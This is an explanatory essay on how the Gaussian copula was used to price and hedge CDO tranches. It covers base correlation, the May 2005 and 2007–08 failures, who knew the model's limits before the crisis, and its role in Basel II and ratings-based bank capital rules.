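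Base correlations usually form a smooth curve, which made them useful for the custom-made tranches that banks sold to clients. To value a tranche covering losses from 4 to 15 percent, a quant could read the base correlations at 4 and 15 percent off the curve. In *Cracking the correlation conundrum*, an article in the trade magazine *Risk*, Patel (2004) added that the new method made it harder for unscrupulous dealers to mislead investors about how cheap a tranche was, but warned that it was no panacea.

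The method fits the prices by making inconsistent assumptions about the same pool, valuing one part of the tranche with a ρ of 0.41 and the other with a ρ of 0.54. If the two values of ρ are far enough apart, the method gives a negative average loss, which is impossible. For example, the lowest tranche loses its full 5 loans' worth almost every time when ρ is 0, while the average loss on the first 20 loans' worth is only 1 loan when ρ is 1. Combining those two results gives the middle tranche an average loss of minus 4 loans.

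This happened in practice, though on a much smaller scale. When Brigo and colleagues fitted base correlations to August 2005 prices, the expected loss on the 6 to 9 percent tranche was slightly negative early in its life.

Quants at rival banks saw the weakness early. In November 2004, O'Kane and Livesey recommended base correlation as a measure in a Lehman Brothers research note, *Base Correlation Explained*, but argued that it was not a proper model of the skew. One quant told MacKenzie and Spears that people called it "not a model but an elaborate interpolation", and that they were right. Interpolation means drawing a curve through known points and reading off the values in between. The curve fits every known price because the quant drew it to fit, which was Rogers's complaint about calibration in general.

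Quants also regretted that the Gaussian copula lacked a feature of Black-Scholes, the standard model for pricing options. An option gives its owner the right to buy or sell something, such as a share, at a fixed price. In the Black-Scholes model, a trader can reproduce an option's payoff by continually adjusting a holding of the share and safe bonds, so the option should cost the same as that holding. If it doesn't, traders can buy the cheaper of the two, sell the more expensive one and keep the difference, which pushes the prices together. The Gaussian copula gave traders no such strategy. The quants whom MacKenzie and Spears interviewed saw the skew as a defect in the model, not as an opportunity for a safe profit.

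### What a shared model was good for

Despite these faults, the Gaussian copula gave traders a common way to quote tranches. Two CDOs can differ in their companies, their length and the size of their tranches, which makes their premiums hard to compare. Implied correlation reduced each tranche to one number. A hedge fund manager described also using it when the two sides reached a deal at the end of the day but left some details for the morning. Because premiums might move overnight, they would agree on an implied correlation of, say, 12 percent and work out the price from it the next day.

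Quoting tranches by correlation worked less well than the traders had hoped, because banks programmed the formula differently. With the same correlation, one bank's software might give a premium of 0.99 percent and another's 1.01 percent, enough to prevent a deal. In 2004, J.P. Morgan's team tried to solve the problem by giving other firms a spreadsheet with Vasicek's large-pool formula, which leaves no room for such differences. The team meant the formula only as a convention for quoting prices, but rival banks told clients that J.P. Morgan had an inaccurate model, pointing out that the formula gave every company the same hedge. By 2006, dealers were giving up correlation for quoting index tranches, though they still used it to negotiate more complicated deals.

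The model was harder to give up for hedging. A hedge ratio, or delta, is the amount of protection a desk should trade on a company to cancel the effect of small changes in that company's credit. Nobody can observe the right ratio, so a desk has to calculate it with a model. A bank's risk controllers calculated their own ratios, almost always with the standard Gaussian copula, and could restrict or stop a trader whose hedges looked wrong. A trader who used the same model would get similar ratios and be allowed to keep trading.

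Traders' pay depended even more directly on the model. Suppose a bank sells a ten-year contract for 100 and calculates that it is worth 95, for an expected profit of 5. If the bank records the profit gradually over the ten years, the trader gets credit for 0.5 a year and will probably have left long before the end. If the bank records all 5 at once as Day 1 profit, it counts towards this year's bonus. One interviewee recalled that in the market's early years, traders sold contracts for 100 that the bank's system valued at about 70. A single trade could bring in $20 million of profit.

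Banks were fairly free to record Day 1 profit until the energy company Enron, which had done the same on its energy contracts, collapsed in 2001. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, collapsed the following year, and regulators and the surviving auditors became much stricter. The journalist Jean Haggerty (2005), writing in the trade magazine *IFR*, explains that from early 2003 an American accounting standard required independent verification of prices. The standard was first intended only for energy, but it also covered credit derivatives.

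To record Day 1 profit, a desk now had to convince its auditors that the inputs to the valuation were observable and that the future income was reasonably certain. Index tranches helped make the inputs observable, and interviewees told MacKenzie and Spears that this was a major reason for creating the market. Auditors accepted a correlation inferred from index prices as observable, partly because the Gaussian copula was the standard way to infer it. To treat the income as reasonably certain, they wanted to see a hedged position, and the same model supplied the hedge ratios. One quant described the model's most important role as "a device for being able to book P&L" (profit and loss).

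The auditors' reasoning was circular. An implied correlation is a market price converted into another unit by the Gaussian copula, so it can't independently support the copula. Using implied correlations did stop traders from inventing a convenient ρ, which was an improvement on the share-price method. But a custom-made tranche on a different list of companies had no market price of its own, so its Day 1 profit still depended on whether the index's correlation curve suited it.

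Banks also had a monthly check on their valuations. Totem, a service run by the data company Markit, sent each trading desk a set of imaginary CDOs to price. The desk's quant submitted prices and received the other banks' anonymized prices in return. A desk whose prices were too far from the average didn't receive them, because Totem suspected such desks of trying to manipulate the results. Accountants and risk controllers took a result near the average as a good sign, and the easiest way to get one was to use the standard model with the same inputs as everyone else. The check could expose a desk that was overvaluing its own positions, but it also encouraged banks to make the same errors, which it couldn't detect.

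### The cost of being right alone

In November 2007, a quant asked MacKenzie and Spears whether a bank could make a fortune if they invented a much better model. Suppose the new model gives a fair premium of 1 percent a year for insuring a tranche and the market pays 1.5 percent, so the desk sells a large amount of protection. If other banks' prices then rise to 2 percent, the desk has to record a loss, because the bank values its positions at market prices. Its hedges may lose money too, since prices are still moving in line with the Gaussian copula. Even if the desk is right about the defaults, it might have to wait ten years to prove it. In the meantime, it can't claim Day 1 profit, and its risk controllers see a badly hedged position that is losing money.

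The quant could instead use what he called "an irrational hedge", which he believed was wrong but which matched how other banks set prices. The common model was better at predicting next week's price because its users were setting that price. J.P. Morgan faced the same pressure. Its team had invented base correlation, but the bank didn't adopt the method for its own valuations until about a year later, after everyone else had.

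Rival models existed by then. In *Valuing Credit Derivatives Using an Implied Copula Approach*, Hull and White (2006) presented one that exactly matched the prices of all the actively traded index tranches by inferring the whole pattern of dependence from those prices, instead of a separate ρ for each tranche. MacKenzie and Spears found one fairly small bank using a different kind of model, developed by the quant Martin Baxter. Even there, the finance department looked at Gaussian base correlations for reference.

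Brigo and colleagues, who had developed a rival model, give more technical reasons for the old model's survival. Hull and White's method could fit all the tranches for one length of contract but not for several lengths at once. The model Brigo and colleagues developed could do both, but it modelled the total loss on the pool without identifying which companies had defaulted, so a desk couldn't use it to calculate a hedge for each company. The few models that avoided this problem were too slow or too little tested for a trading floor. A bank would also have had to rebuild its software around any replacement.

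Until about 2005, desks had no adequate substitute for the Gaussian copula, and the later substitutes had practical drawbacks. This weakens the claim that organisation alone kept the model in place. But the uses that MacKenzie and Spears describe would have favoured any model that every bank already shared. A more accurate formula, if shared as widely, would have been just as useful for claiming Day 1 profit and as hard to replace when somebody found its faults.

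### May 2005

The first serious test of these arrangements came two years before the financial crisis and began with single-tranche CDOs. By selling these CDOs, banks had in effect bought protection on many mezzanine tranches, so they would have to record losses if the price of that protection fell. To reduce this risk, they sold hedge funds similar protection on mezzanine index tranches. The hedge funds more than covered the cost by selling protection on the lowest, or equity, tranches.

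The funds chose the amounts so that they would gain or lose little from a general change in companies' credit quality. Packer and Wooldridge (2005), in *Overview*, a Bank for International Settlements market review, describe a version of the trade that used the whole index as the hedge. That version earned 3 to 4 percentage points a year in early 2005.

The remaining danger was a fall in correlation. In the 100-loan example with a shared downturn, the lowest tranche loses 2.3 loans on average and the middle tranche loses 1.5. A fund that has sold protection on the lowest tranche and bought it on the middle one therefore expects to pay out 0.8 more than it receives, and charges enough premium to cover the difference. If investors decide that the loans will default independently, the average losses become 4.1 and 0.9, and the expected net payment rises to 3.2. The fund's position is then worth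 much less, even though the pool's average loss hasn't changed.

On March 16, General Motors (GM) warned that its earnings would be lower than forecast. The yearly cost of insuring its debt jumped to 4.73 percent, and rose about 4 more percentage points over the next month. On May 5, Standard & Poor's cut the ratings of GM and Ford to junk. The two companies accounted for about 3 percent of the investment-grade bond market, and many CDOs included them. The economy was doing well, so investors mainly feared that a few companies would fail for reasons of their own. Such failures would hurt sellers of protection on equity tranches, who pay from the first default, but hardly affect mezzanine tranches.

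According to MacKenzie and Spears's interviewees, one large hedge fund then decided to exit the trade. It had to buy protection on equity tranches, which drove up the price and caused losses for every other fund with the same trade. Some of those funds exited too and also had to sell their mezzanine protection, and its price fell. Packer and Wooldridge report that mezzanine premiums sometimes moved in the opposite direction to the index as a whole, so the usual hedges added to the losses.

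Several hedge funds and some banks lost large amounts, but no famous firm failed, and the trouble had little effect on other markets. Some of the losses were unrelated to the copula. Other investors had bet that the price gap between GM's convertible bonds and a matching set of bonds and options would narrow. They lost money on both sides when an investor's offer lifted GM's share price by 18 percent the day before the downgrade.

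Models also stopped working on some days, when premiums for mezzanine tranches fell so low that no correlation could reproduce them. MacKenzie and Spears report that this affected standard base correlation models, but Brigo and colleagues write that quants could fit base correlation to almost all market conditions before the crisis. The accounts may differ because the quant whom MacKenzie and Spears quote on this point was describing his own variant, which used random correlation, although he said the problem was more widespread.

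People disagreed about how much the model was to blame. *Slices of Risk* (Whitehouse 2005) described the losses in *The Wall Street Journal*, under a headline about hedge funds misusing the formula. A banker told the *Financial Times* that people had thought the models "almost infallible". But an interviewee told MacKenzie and Spears that no trader was stupid enough to think a hedge against general credit movements covered everything.

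Matt King, a credit strategist at Citigroup, gave Haggerty an explanation that fits the evidence better. He said equity tranches fell much further than the model predicted because almost everybody had made the same trade and wanted to get out. He argued that prices would have moved in the opposite direction if traders had held the opposite positions. King blamed traders for relying too much on the model, which could not measure how many others were relying on it.

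In May 2005, implied correlation reflected who had to buy and sell as well as beliefs about default, although traders spoke of it as a property of the companies. *Liquidity Risk and Correlation Risk*, a study of the downgrades by Schaefer, Acharya and Zhang, supports this view. It found that the bonds and credit default swaps of companies in all industries, not only car makers, moved together unusually closely during the sell-off. Yet the correlation implied by equity tranches fell sharply at the same time.

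The desks changed little afterwards. Haggerty reported that Deutsche Bank was valuing correlation that autumn with the same models as in the spring.

### The failures of 2007 and 2008, and the repair

The next failure lasted longer and had a different cause. Quants usually assumed that creditors would recover 40 percent of what a defaulting company owed, roughly the historical average. Under that assumption, an index could lose no more than 60 percent of its value, even if every company in it defaulted. A tranche that bore only losses above 60 percent was therefore safe in the model, whatever the value of ρ. But on March 25, 2008, buyers were offering 0.24 percent a year for five years of protection on that tranche of the European index.

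The same assumption also caused trouble for the tranche of the main American index that bore losses from 15 to 30 percent. During 2008, quants often could not match its market price, even with base correlation at its maximum of 1. The price of the whole index fixes the total expected loss, which the model divides among the tranches. If losses stop at 60 percent, the part above 30 percent can bear at most half of that total. Market prices implied a larger share for the highest tranches, so the model assigned too much of the loss to the 15 to 30 percent tranche.

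Quants repaired the model by letting the recovery rate vary with the common factor $Z$. In a bad economy, more companies default and creditors recover less from each, as tends to happen in real recessions. The average recovery rate can stay at 40 percent, so the model still matches the prices of credit default swaps on single companies. But losses in a catastrophe can now exceed 60 percent of the index, which puts the highest tranches at risk. This change allowed desks to fit market prices on most days. Brigo and colleagues note that the model still failed on some dates and that base correlation could still produce negative losses.

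The repair also made hedging stranger. *The Impossible Trio in CDO Modeling* (2010), by Schertzer, Li and Khan, three quants at Barclays Capital, proved that no CDO model can have all of three desirable properties. (This is Yadong Li, not David X. Li.) The first is that the highest tranches can lose money. The second is that protection on a tranche never loses value when a company on the list looks more likely to default. The third is that nothing jumps in value when a company that was certain to default defaults and pays what creditors expected.

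Suppose someone owns protection on a tranche that bears only losses above 60 percent, and the companies default one after another, each paying creditors the expected 40 percent of its debt. Once all of them have defaulted, losses total 60 percent, so they have not reached the tranche and the protection is worthless. It was worth something at the start, so at least one default must have reduced its value. But if protection never loses value as a company approaches default, and its value does not jump at the default itself, no default can reduce it. The three properties therefore contradict each other.

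| Recovery rate in the model | Highest tranches can lose money | Protection never loses value as a company gets riskier | No jump at an expected default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | No | Yes | Yes |
| Varies | Yes | Yes | No |
| Varies, but becomes certain as default approaches | Yes | No | Yes |

Schertzer and colleagues preferred the last version. Its drawback is that a desk that has bought protection on a tranche may have to hedge it by buying more protection on the riskiest companies, when it would normally sell some. In their example, this happened once a company's premium passed about 20 percent a year. They thought this drawback was acceptable because a desk has no good way to hedge a sudden jump.

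MacKenzie and Spears see the repair as more evidence for their explanation. The market had shrunk, and traders, accountants and risk controllers already understood the old model, so banks judged it cheaper to fix than to replace. MacKenzie and Spears described the model as still dominant in 2014, but their account is too old to show whether it remains the standard for index tranches in 2025 and 2026. Banks still need to agree on valuations with each other and their auditors, which is a reason to expect that they still use it, but a change of dealers or software since 2014 could have changed the practice.

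### What the desks lost

By 2004, credit derivatives such as CDOs were bringing in as much as a third of investment banks' revenue from bonds and similar products. The desks that traded them had very bad days in 2007 and 2008, but their losses were on the order of a billion dollars, which a global bank can survive. MacKenzie and Spears estimate that it would take a loss of $20 billion to $50 billion to break such a bank. These figures come from interviews rather than the desks' accounts, and people who had worked with the models had a reason to play down the damage.

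Even so, the difference in scale is large, as banks' published write-downs on ABS CDOs indicate. Those CDOs often belonged to other departments, whose staff relied on ratings or on simple forecasts of mortgage payments. One firm that managed ABS CDOs had no model of its own, and a senior figure there gave MacKenzie a blank stare when he asked which correlation model it had used.

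## Who knew the model's limits before the crisis

Many quants on corporate desks knew the formula's faults and kept using it for other reasons. People replying to Salmon usually say this of the formula's users in general, but it can hardly have been true of the senior figure whose firm managed ABS CDOs without any correlation model. The claim therefore needs to be tested separately for each group of users and each fault.

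### Eight early interviews

The best evidence that bankers knew the model's limits comes from MacKenzie and Spears. They use the term "model dope" for someone who believes a model's results without question, which is how journalists often describe bankers. They adapted it from the sociologist Harold Garfinkel, who complained that social theorists treated people as "cultural dopes" who only follow their culture's rules. MacKenzie and Spears point out that researchers who have watched bankers at work have not found any model dopes. Daniel Beunza and David Stark, for instance, studied traders who knew their models could be wrong and used them partly to work out what other traders believed.

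Only 8 of MacKenzie and Spears's 29 interviews with quants took place before the crisis began in summer 2007. The early ones matter most because people who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how clearly they saw it coming (hindsight bias). After 2008, quants also had a reputation to protect, because the public was blaming their formula, and this gave them a reason to say they had always distrusted it.

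MacKenzie and Spears set out to study how correlation had become something people could trade, but five of the eight early interviewees also discussed whether the model was any good. Four of the five were negative. One had developed a rival model, so his low opinion is unsurprising. When asked why he found the Gaussian copula unsatisfactory, he joked that the interviewers might run out of tape. The other three are more persuasive because all had helped develop the Gaussian copula models they were criticising.

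The fifth, a junior quant at a hedge fund, came closest to defending the model. He liked its flexibility and speed and thought there would always be a place for it. But he conceded that it "doesn't have fat tails", meaning it understates the chance of extreme events, and he was trying out a t copula.

All five complained that the model did not fit market prices with a single correlation. Three also objected that its prices, unlike those of the Black-Scholes model, did not follow from a hedging strategy. In February 2007 an interviewee added that the model had no dynamics and was "just a way of bolting together" separate distributions. None of the criticisms that MacKenzie and Spears report from these early interviews concerns mortgages.

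Five people are enough to disprove the claim that nobody knew, but far too few to show what most quants thought. If only 34 percent of all quants disliked the model, a random group of five would still include at least four critics about one time in 20. The three interviewees who didn't discuss the matter may have been content with the model, in which case only four of the eight were critical. The group also wasn't random, and people who help to build a model usually know its faults better than people who only run it. MacKenzie wrote in 2008 that no insider had expressed complete confidence in the model before the crisis, but he was probably drawing on many of the same conversations.

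Even the early interviews may contain some hindsight, as MacKenzie and Spears acknowledge, because the first took place in 2006, after the losses of May 2005 had embarrassed many users of the model. Documents written before May 2005 don't have this problem.

### Warnings in print

The oldest warning is a 1998 report by Paul Embrechts, Alexander McNeil and Daniel Straumann on how correlation can mislead risk managers. They pointed out that under a Gaussian copula, extreme events become independent in the limit. Embrechts presented the work at Columbia University in late March 1999. According to Donnelly and Embrechts, David Li told him in the coffee break that he wanted to apply copulas to CDOs. Li's paper appeared a year later and did not discuss the problem.

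In *Multivariate Extremes, Geometry & the Financial Crisis*, a set of slides from after the crisis, Embrechts sums this up as "I (we) did notice and warned very early on!" He certainly described the mathematical property early, but the report came out before Li's paper and mentioned copulas only in passing, so it could not have warned anyone against a particular use of Li's model. In 2001, Embrechts and several economists gave a more direct warning to the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks. They said that statistical models underestimated the risk of different assets falling together, and that relying heavily on rating agencies was misguided. Donnelly and Embrechts recall that the committee hardly reacted, and that people in finance often dismissed such warnings with "It's academic".

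In 2003 the investment bank Nomura, where Mark Adelson was an analyst, warned of the models' limits in a study called *What a Coincidence?*, published after many CDOs and securities backed by aircraft or franchise loans had lost their ratings. According to a summary in Asset Securitization Report, *Nomura finds limitations in Monte Carlo*, the simulations used for these products had missed important correlations. They also almost never allowed for correlations that change over time, as they do when a downturn hits many borrowers at once. The problem was worse for a CDO made of such securities, because it contained two layers of model risk.

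That describes the structure of an ABS CDO exactly. However, Nomura was concerned about assets that analysts could not judge from the past performance of similar pools. Home loans had such a record, so the concern did not seem to apply to them.

The trade press covered corporate CDOs more critically. GlobalCapital's *Correlation Trades Causing Concern*, from around 2004, quotes Frederick Horton of the investment firm Trust Company of the West as saying that dealers' books "look like an accident waiting to happen". A manager with a portfolio of about $40 billion said that doubts about correlation were one reason he hadn't yet bought single-tranche CDOs. A strategist identified the main danger, a shock to one company that left the others unaffected, but he thought the risk would become serious only if about a tenth of a dealer's portfolio defaulted in this way. In May 2005, however, two downgrades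 caused large losses without any defaults.

That September, Whitehouse described the model's limits on the front page of *The Wall Street Journal*. Li told him that the most dangerous part "is when people believe everything coming out of it". Li admitted that the model took a snapshot of each company's credit and ignored how it might change, but said there was no better model yet. Duffie thought the market had used the model beyond its proper limits. J.P. Morgan's head of market risk said the bank was "not stupid enough" to believe the model was omniscient, and used many other measures.

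Donnelly and Embrechts consider Whitehouse's article sufficient proof that people in industry and academia were well aware of the model's inadequacy. It is good proof of this for corporate debt. But Whitehouse mentions mortgages only once, as the loans that banks pooled before they began pooling corporate bonds, and does not discuss ABS CDOs.

### People who trusted the results

Some people did trust the models. The banker told Gillian Tett of the *Financial Times* in May 2005, only days after the event, that people had thought them "almost infallible", but the banker was describing other people's beliefs. The interviewee told MacKenzie and Spears that no trader was so stupid, but that was in January 2007, after more time to tidy up the story. Both may have been right about the people they knew.

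Alex Reyfman, head of credit derivatives research at Bear Stearns, is a clearer example. In the same *GlobalCapital* article that quotes Horton, he said that the risks of dealers' correlation books were fairly clear and that large market moves should not produce surprise gains or losses. He was speaking for a dealer and so had a reason to sound confident, but he was still an expert, and his remark makes it hard to argue that every specialist was a sceptic.

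The firms that held the highest tranches of ABS CDOs often had no valuation model whose limits they could have recognized. Donnelly and Embrechts cite a 2008 review by bank supervisors, which found that few firms had used valuation models for their subprime super-senior tranches before the third quarter of 2007. The ABS CDO manager who gave MacKenzie a blank stare in response to his question didn't need such a model for his business, because he could download S&P's CDO Evaluator and check that a planned deal would get the ratings he wanted.

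Anyone who buys a tranche because it is rated AAA accepts the output of the rating agency's model, perhaps without knowing that the model exists. Such a buyer is arguably a "model dope", someone who accepts a model's output uncritically, even without having studied that output. We can't learn from interviews with quants how common this was, because quants are the people least likely to do it.

Many arrangers were certainly not naive about the ratings. About a year before the crisis, an interviewee told MacKenzie and Spears that "the game" was to create highly rated tranches that paid much more than bonds with the same rating. Two others said they had used optimization programs to find the highest-paying pools that would still get large AAA tranches. They knew that the ratings missed some risks, but this doesn't mean they expected all the assets in a pool to fail together.

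### Four things to know

The phrase "the model's limits" covers at least four separate facts, and different people knew them.

| Fact | Who knew it before summer 2007 | What some of them did about it |
|---|---|---|
| The Gaussian copula has thin tails | Academic statisticians and many quants | Published warnings, tried other copulas |
| The model did not fit tranche prices | Quants and traders in corporate CDOs | Adopted base correlation |
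| A ρ of 0.3 was too low for mortgage securities | Very few people | Mostly nothing |
| House prices could fall nationwide | Many people, as a possibility | Stopped buying, or bet against subprime |

The third fact was the least widely known, although analysts knew the general principle behind it. GlobalCapital's *Structured Finance CDOs*, an undated guide that seems to predate the crisis, notes that securities backed by pools are usually considered more correlated than companies. But analysts couldn't tell from this principle how much more correlated they were, and S&P believed that a correlation of 0.3 already allowed for a rise in worse times.

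People at J.P. Morgan had serious doubts as early as 1999, when the German bank Bayerische Landesbank asked them to build a CDO from $14 billion of securities backed by mortgages and other debt, mainly consumer debt. MacKenzie (2009) describes the deal in *All Those Arrows*, a review of Tett's book on J.P. Morgan's credit derivatives team. Terri Duhon, who led the deal, recalled colleagues saying they shouldn't do it because the pool was "way too correlated". Krishna Varikooty, the team's mathematician, worried about a correlation risk he could not quantify.

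The team went ahead, but with a very cautious design. About 95 percent of the securities were rated AAA, and none contained subprime mortgages. Afterwards the bank built only one more large CDO of this type and a limited number of smaller ones, and it avoided the catastrophic losses its rivals suffered. Duhon gave her account after the crisis had begun, so hindsight may have affected it, but the bank had made these decisions before then.

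By 2009 MacKenzie had found only one person outside J.P. Morgan who remembered thinking at the time that the correlation estimates were much too low. This man had once worked as an auditor, checking the tables that sellers of mortgage securities gave to buyers. One day he accidentally checked a table against the loan data for a different security, and the figures matched almost perfectly. He concluded that the two were in effect "the same deal". Each seller had spread its loans across the country to make its security safer, but this had made the securities nearly identical, so they would all do badly together in a severe slump. The CDO specialists who calculated a correlation of 0.8 in about 2006 reached the same conclusion mathematically but never published it.

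Both of these cases rest on memories recorded after the crisis, so "very few" may overstate how many people knew the model's limits beforehand. Neither case led to a public warning that rating agencies could have ignored.

Far more people knew that house prices could fall. In 1992 the economist Joseph Stiglitz wrote that banks had shown ignorance of two basic aspects of risk, the importance of correlation and the possibility of price declines. S&P's mortgage group used the Great Depression as its test for AAA ratings. According to Salmon, bankers who securitized mortgages knew that a national fall in house prices would ruin many AAA securities. GlobalCapital's *Delegates Fear Housing Market's Impact on ABS CDOs* reports that market participants worried about how closely CDOs had become tied to housing. An analyst at Nomura said recent deals were 90 to 100 percent residential.

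People can know that something could happen without expecting it or giving it enough weight in a calculation. Kai Gilkes told Salmon that everyone was "pinning their hopes" on rising prices. Donnelly and Embrechts write that many people believed prices could only go up and brushed aside risk managers who disagreed.

Specialists in mortgage securities were also slow to notice that the loans were changing. MacKenzie found that some began to distrust the old link between credit scores and defaults, but apparently not until 2006. One reason for the distrust was a small online trade in credit histories, in which a person with a poor score could pay one or two thousand dollars to become an authorised user of a stranger's credit card. The stranger's good record would raise the person's score within a month or two.

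### Why doubts about the copula did not help

Knowledge of the Gaussian copula's thin tails could in principle have stopped the AAA ratings. For a pool of BBB mortgage securities, the rating agencies used a default probability of 0.488 percent and a ρ of 0.3. With those inputs, the chance that more than 30 percent of the securities default is 0.0045 percent under the Gaussian copula. Under a t copula with 4 degrees of freedom, it is about 0.24 percent, more than 50 times as high. By S&P's standard, the senior tranche would then have earned only BBB, and the CDO would have made no sense. An analyst could have reached this result without knowing that the ρ of 0.3 was wrong or that house prices were about to fall.

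But the t copula's degrees of freedom would have been a guess. With so few defaults on record, nobody could have shown that 4 was a better choice than 30, which gives a result much closer to the Gaussian. Coval and colleagues found that modest errors in the inputs were enough to give a AAA security a reasonable chance of default, so an analyst who distrusted the model still needed accurate estimates.

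The quants who had these suspicions also seldom worked on mortgages, and their departments had surprisingly little to do with the mortgage departments. One of MacKenzie and Spears's interviewees said that the people working on asset-backed securities had "different roles and different attitudes". Another, who believed that proper modelling starts from market prices, described the products that caused the catastrophic losses as "either less quanted or not quanted at all".

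Knowing that the model didn't fit prices was even less useful for mortgages, because they had no traded index tranches to compare it with until 2007. Quants could correct the model for corporate tranches without learning anything about American homeowners.

Some people who expected trouble in housing also failed to see the danger of correlation. The Morgan Stanley group that bet against subprime mortgages still trusted the top tranches of CDOs made from them. By 2005 AIG had seen lending standards fall and had decided to stop insuring new CDOs that contained subprime loans, but it kept the contracts it had already sold. At the end of 2007 it was still insuring $78 billion of CDOs with mixed pools, typically about half of them exposed to subprime. In August 2007 the head of the unit responsible said it was hard to imagine a reasonable scenario in which those contracts would lose even one dollar.

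## The same model in bank capital rules

Bank supervisors also used the Gaussian copula in their rules on regulatory capital. This is the money from shareholders and some long-term lenders that a bank must have so that these investors bear its losses before depositors do. The riskier an asset is under the rules, the more capital a bank needs to hold it.

The model entered bank capital rules in two ways. Basel II, an international agreement of 2004, used Vasicek's version as a formula for the capital a bank must hold against each loan. Some rules also tied capital to credit ratings, so a AAA rating that an agency had produced with its own model reduced the capital a bank needed.

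### One bad year in 1,000

Under the first Basel accord, from 1988, a loan to a company required capital of 8 percent of its value, however safe the company was. Basel II allowed banks with approved systems to estimate each borrower's default probability, $p$, and enter it into a formula. The Basel Committee's *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005) sets out the calculation. Before an adjustment for the length of the loan, the capital required as a share of the loan is

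$$K = \text{LGD} \times \left[N\!\left(\frac{N^{-1}(p) + \sqrt{\rho}\,N^{-1}(0.999)}{\sqrt{1-\rho}}\right) - p\right].$$

LGD, or loss given default, is the share of the loan that the bank loses if the borrower defaults. The term beginning with $N$ is the conditional default probability from Vasicek's model when the common factor $Z$ is −3.09, a level it falls below in one year out of 1,000. Subtracting $p$ removes the average loss, which banks should cover from ordinary income and provisions.

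Banks don't choose ρ. For large companies, the Basel Committee's rule is almost exactly

$$\rho = 0.12 + 0.12\,e^{-50p},$$

so ρ runs from 0.24 for the safest companies down to 0.12 for the riskiest. Small firms get a value up to 0.04 lower. A company with a 1 percent chance of default in a year has a ρ of 0.193, and the fraction in the formula is

$$\frac{-2.326 + 0.439 \times 3.090}{0.898} = -1.08.$$

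A standard normal variable falls below −1.08 about 14.0 percent of the time, so in the bad year 14.0 percent of such companies default. If the bank loses 45 percent of each defaulted loan, it needs capital of 0.45 × (14.0 − 1.0), or 5.9 percent of the loan. The adjustment for a loan lasting two and a half years raises this to 7.4 percent, a little below the old 8 percent.

| Loan | ρ | Loss given default | Default rate in the bad year | Capital before adjustment | Capital for a 2.5-year loan |
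|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company, $p$ = 0.1% | 0.234 | 45% | 3.4% | 1.5% | 2.4% |
| Company, $p$ = 1% | 0.193 | 45% | 14.0% | 5.9% | 7.4% |
| Company, $p$ = 2% | 0.164 | 45% | 19.0% | 7.7% | 9.2% |
| Home loan, $p$ = 1% | 0.15 | 25% | 11.0% | 2.5% | no adjustment |

The capital requirement depends heavily on ρ. Raising ρ to 0.3 would increase the requirement for a loan to the company with a 1 percent default probability from 5.9 percent to 9.6 percent, before the adjustment.

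The Basel Committee wanted the capital for a loan to depend only on that loan and not on the rest of the bank's portfolio, because most banks and supervisors would have found anything else too complicated. Essentially only a model with a single common factor and very many small loans has this property. So the supervisors, like the trading desks, used the model for a practical reason that had little to do with how well it described defaults.

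The drawback is that the formula ignores concentration. A bank that lends only to property developers needs the same capital as one that lends to every industry, if the loans have the same $p$ and LGD. The Committee knew this and set up the formula for well-diversified banks, leaving supervisors to deal with the others case by case.

The Committee took the values of ρ for corporate loans from supervisors' records of company defaults. For home loans and other consumer debt, it partly worked backwards from the capital that large banks already thought they needed, looking for the ρ at which the formula gave roughly the same amount. This resembles the calibration that Rogers complained about, since any optimism in the banks' own figures would pass into the rule. But the Committee also used historical losses, and it set the standard as high as one year in 1,000 partly to allow for errors in the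 estimates and the model.

### Which rules applied from 2004 to 2007

Basel II was an agreement among supervisors and had no effect on a bank until the bank's country adopted it. The Committee's transition rules, published by the BIS, allowed banks to use the simpler version of the formula from the end of 2006 and the advanced version a year later. In the first year, a bank's capital could not fall below 95 percent of what the 1988 accord would have required.

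| Period | American commercial banks | European banks |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 to 2006 | 1988 accord, plus an American rule of 2001 on tranches | 1988 accord |
| 2007 | The same | 1988 accord, or the simpler Basel II formula with a 95 percent floor |
| 2008 | The same, while the largest banks prepared for Basel II | Basel II, with a floor of 90 percent for banks using the formula |

*The Basel Accords* (Congressional Research Service, February 2006) still described uncertainty about how the United States would adopt Basel II. American regulators issued their final rule for the largest banks only in December 2007, after the crisis had begun. UBS calculated its capital ratios under the 1988 Basel accord until the start of 2008 (UBS, 2008).

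The formula therefore can't explain why banks accumulated ABS CDOs. By the time any European bank could use it, most of the disastrous CDOs already existed, and the floor allowed almost no reduction in capital. The large American investment banks are a partial exception, because from 2004 the SEC let them calculate capital for the whole group using methods based on Basel II. But these banks mostly held securities and derivatives for trading, and the formula was for loans.

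Banks could still have bought super-senior tranches because they expected the new rules to require less capital for them. Basel II did reduce the requirement, but through separate securitization provisions that relied largely on credit ratings.

### How a AAA grade saved capital

American regulators had already adopted a ratings-based rule for tranches, which took effect in January 2002. Under the Federal Register's *Risk-Based Capital Guidelines; Capital Adequacy Guidelines; Capital Maintenance* (2001), a bank multiplied its exposure to a tranche by a risk weight and had to hold 8 percent of the result as capital. The weights were 20 percent for tranches rated AAA or AA, 50 percent for A, 100 percent for BBB and 200 percent for BB. An unrated tranche could use the rating of a traded tranche below it, so a super-senior tranche didn't need its own rating.

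The regulators wanted capital to follow risk more closely. To discourage rating shopping, the rule made a bank use the lowest rating of a traded tranche, and it required a dollar of capital for every dollar of some of the riskiest holdings. But it also made the capital for an ABS CDO depend on a rating agency's choice of ρ. For example, suppose the earlier pool of BBB mortgage securities is worth $100 million and a bank keeps the senior tranche, which bears losses above 30 percent.

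| ρ between the BBB securities | Best grade for the senior tranche | Weight | Capital for the $70 million tranche |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | AAA | 20% | $1.1 million |
| 0.5 | A | 50% | $2.8 million |
| 0.8 | BBB | 100% | $5.6 million |

A bank that owned $70 million of the BBB securities directly would also need $5.6 million of capital. The agencies' ρ of about 0.3 therefore cut the required capital by four fifths, although nobody at the bank or its regulator had to use the copula or know about it.

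This mattered because super-senior tranches paid so little. Suppose a bank borrows $1 billion at the benchmark interest rate and buys a tranche paying a quarter of a percentage point more. It earns $2.5 million a year. If it must hold 8 percent capital, or $80 million, its return on that capital is about 3 percent, which few shareholders would accept. With a 20 percent risk weight, the same tranche requires only $16 million of capital, and the return is about 16 percent.

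The Mercatus Center's *The Recourse Rule and Its Role in the Last Crisis* summarises a study of how American banks responded. The study compares bank groups that had sent regulators comments on the proposed rule with those that had not. Highly rated tranches and similar assets grew from an estimated 1 percent of the portfolio to about 7 percent by early 2007 among the commenters, but stayed at about 1 percent among the others.

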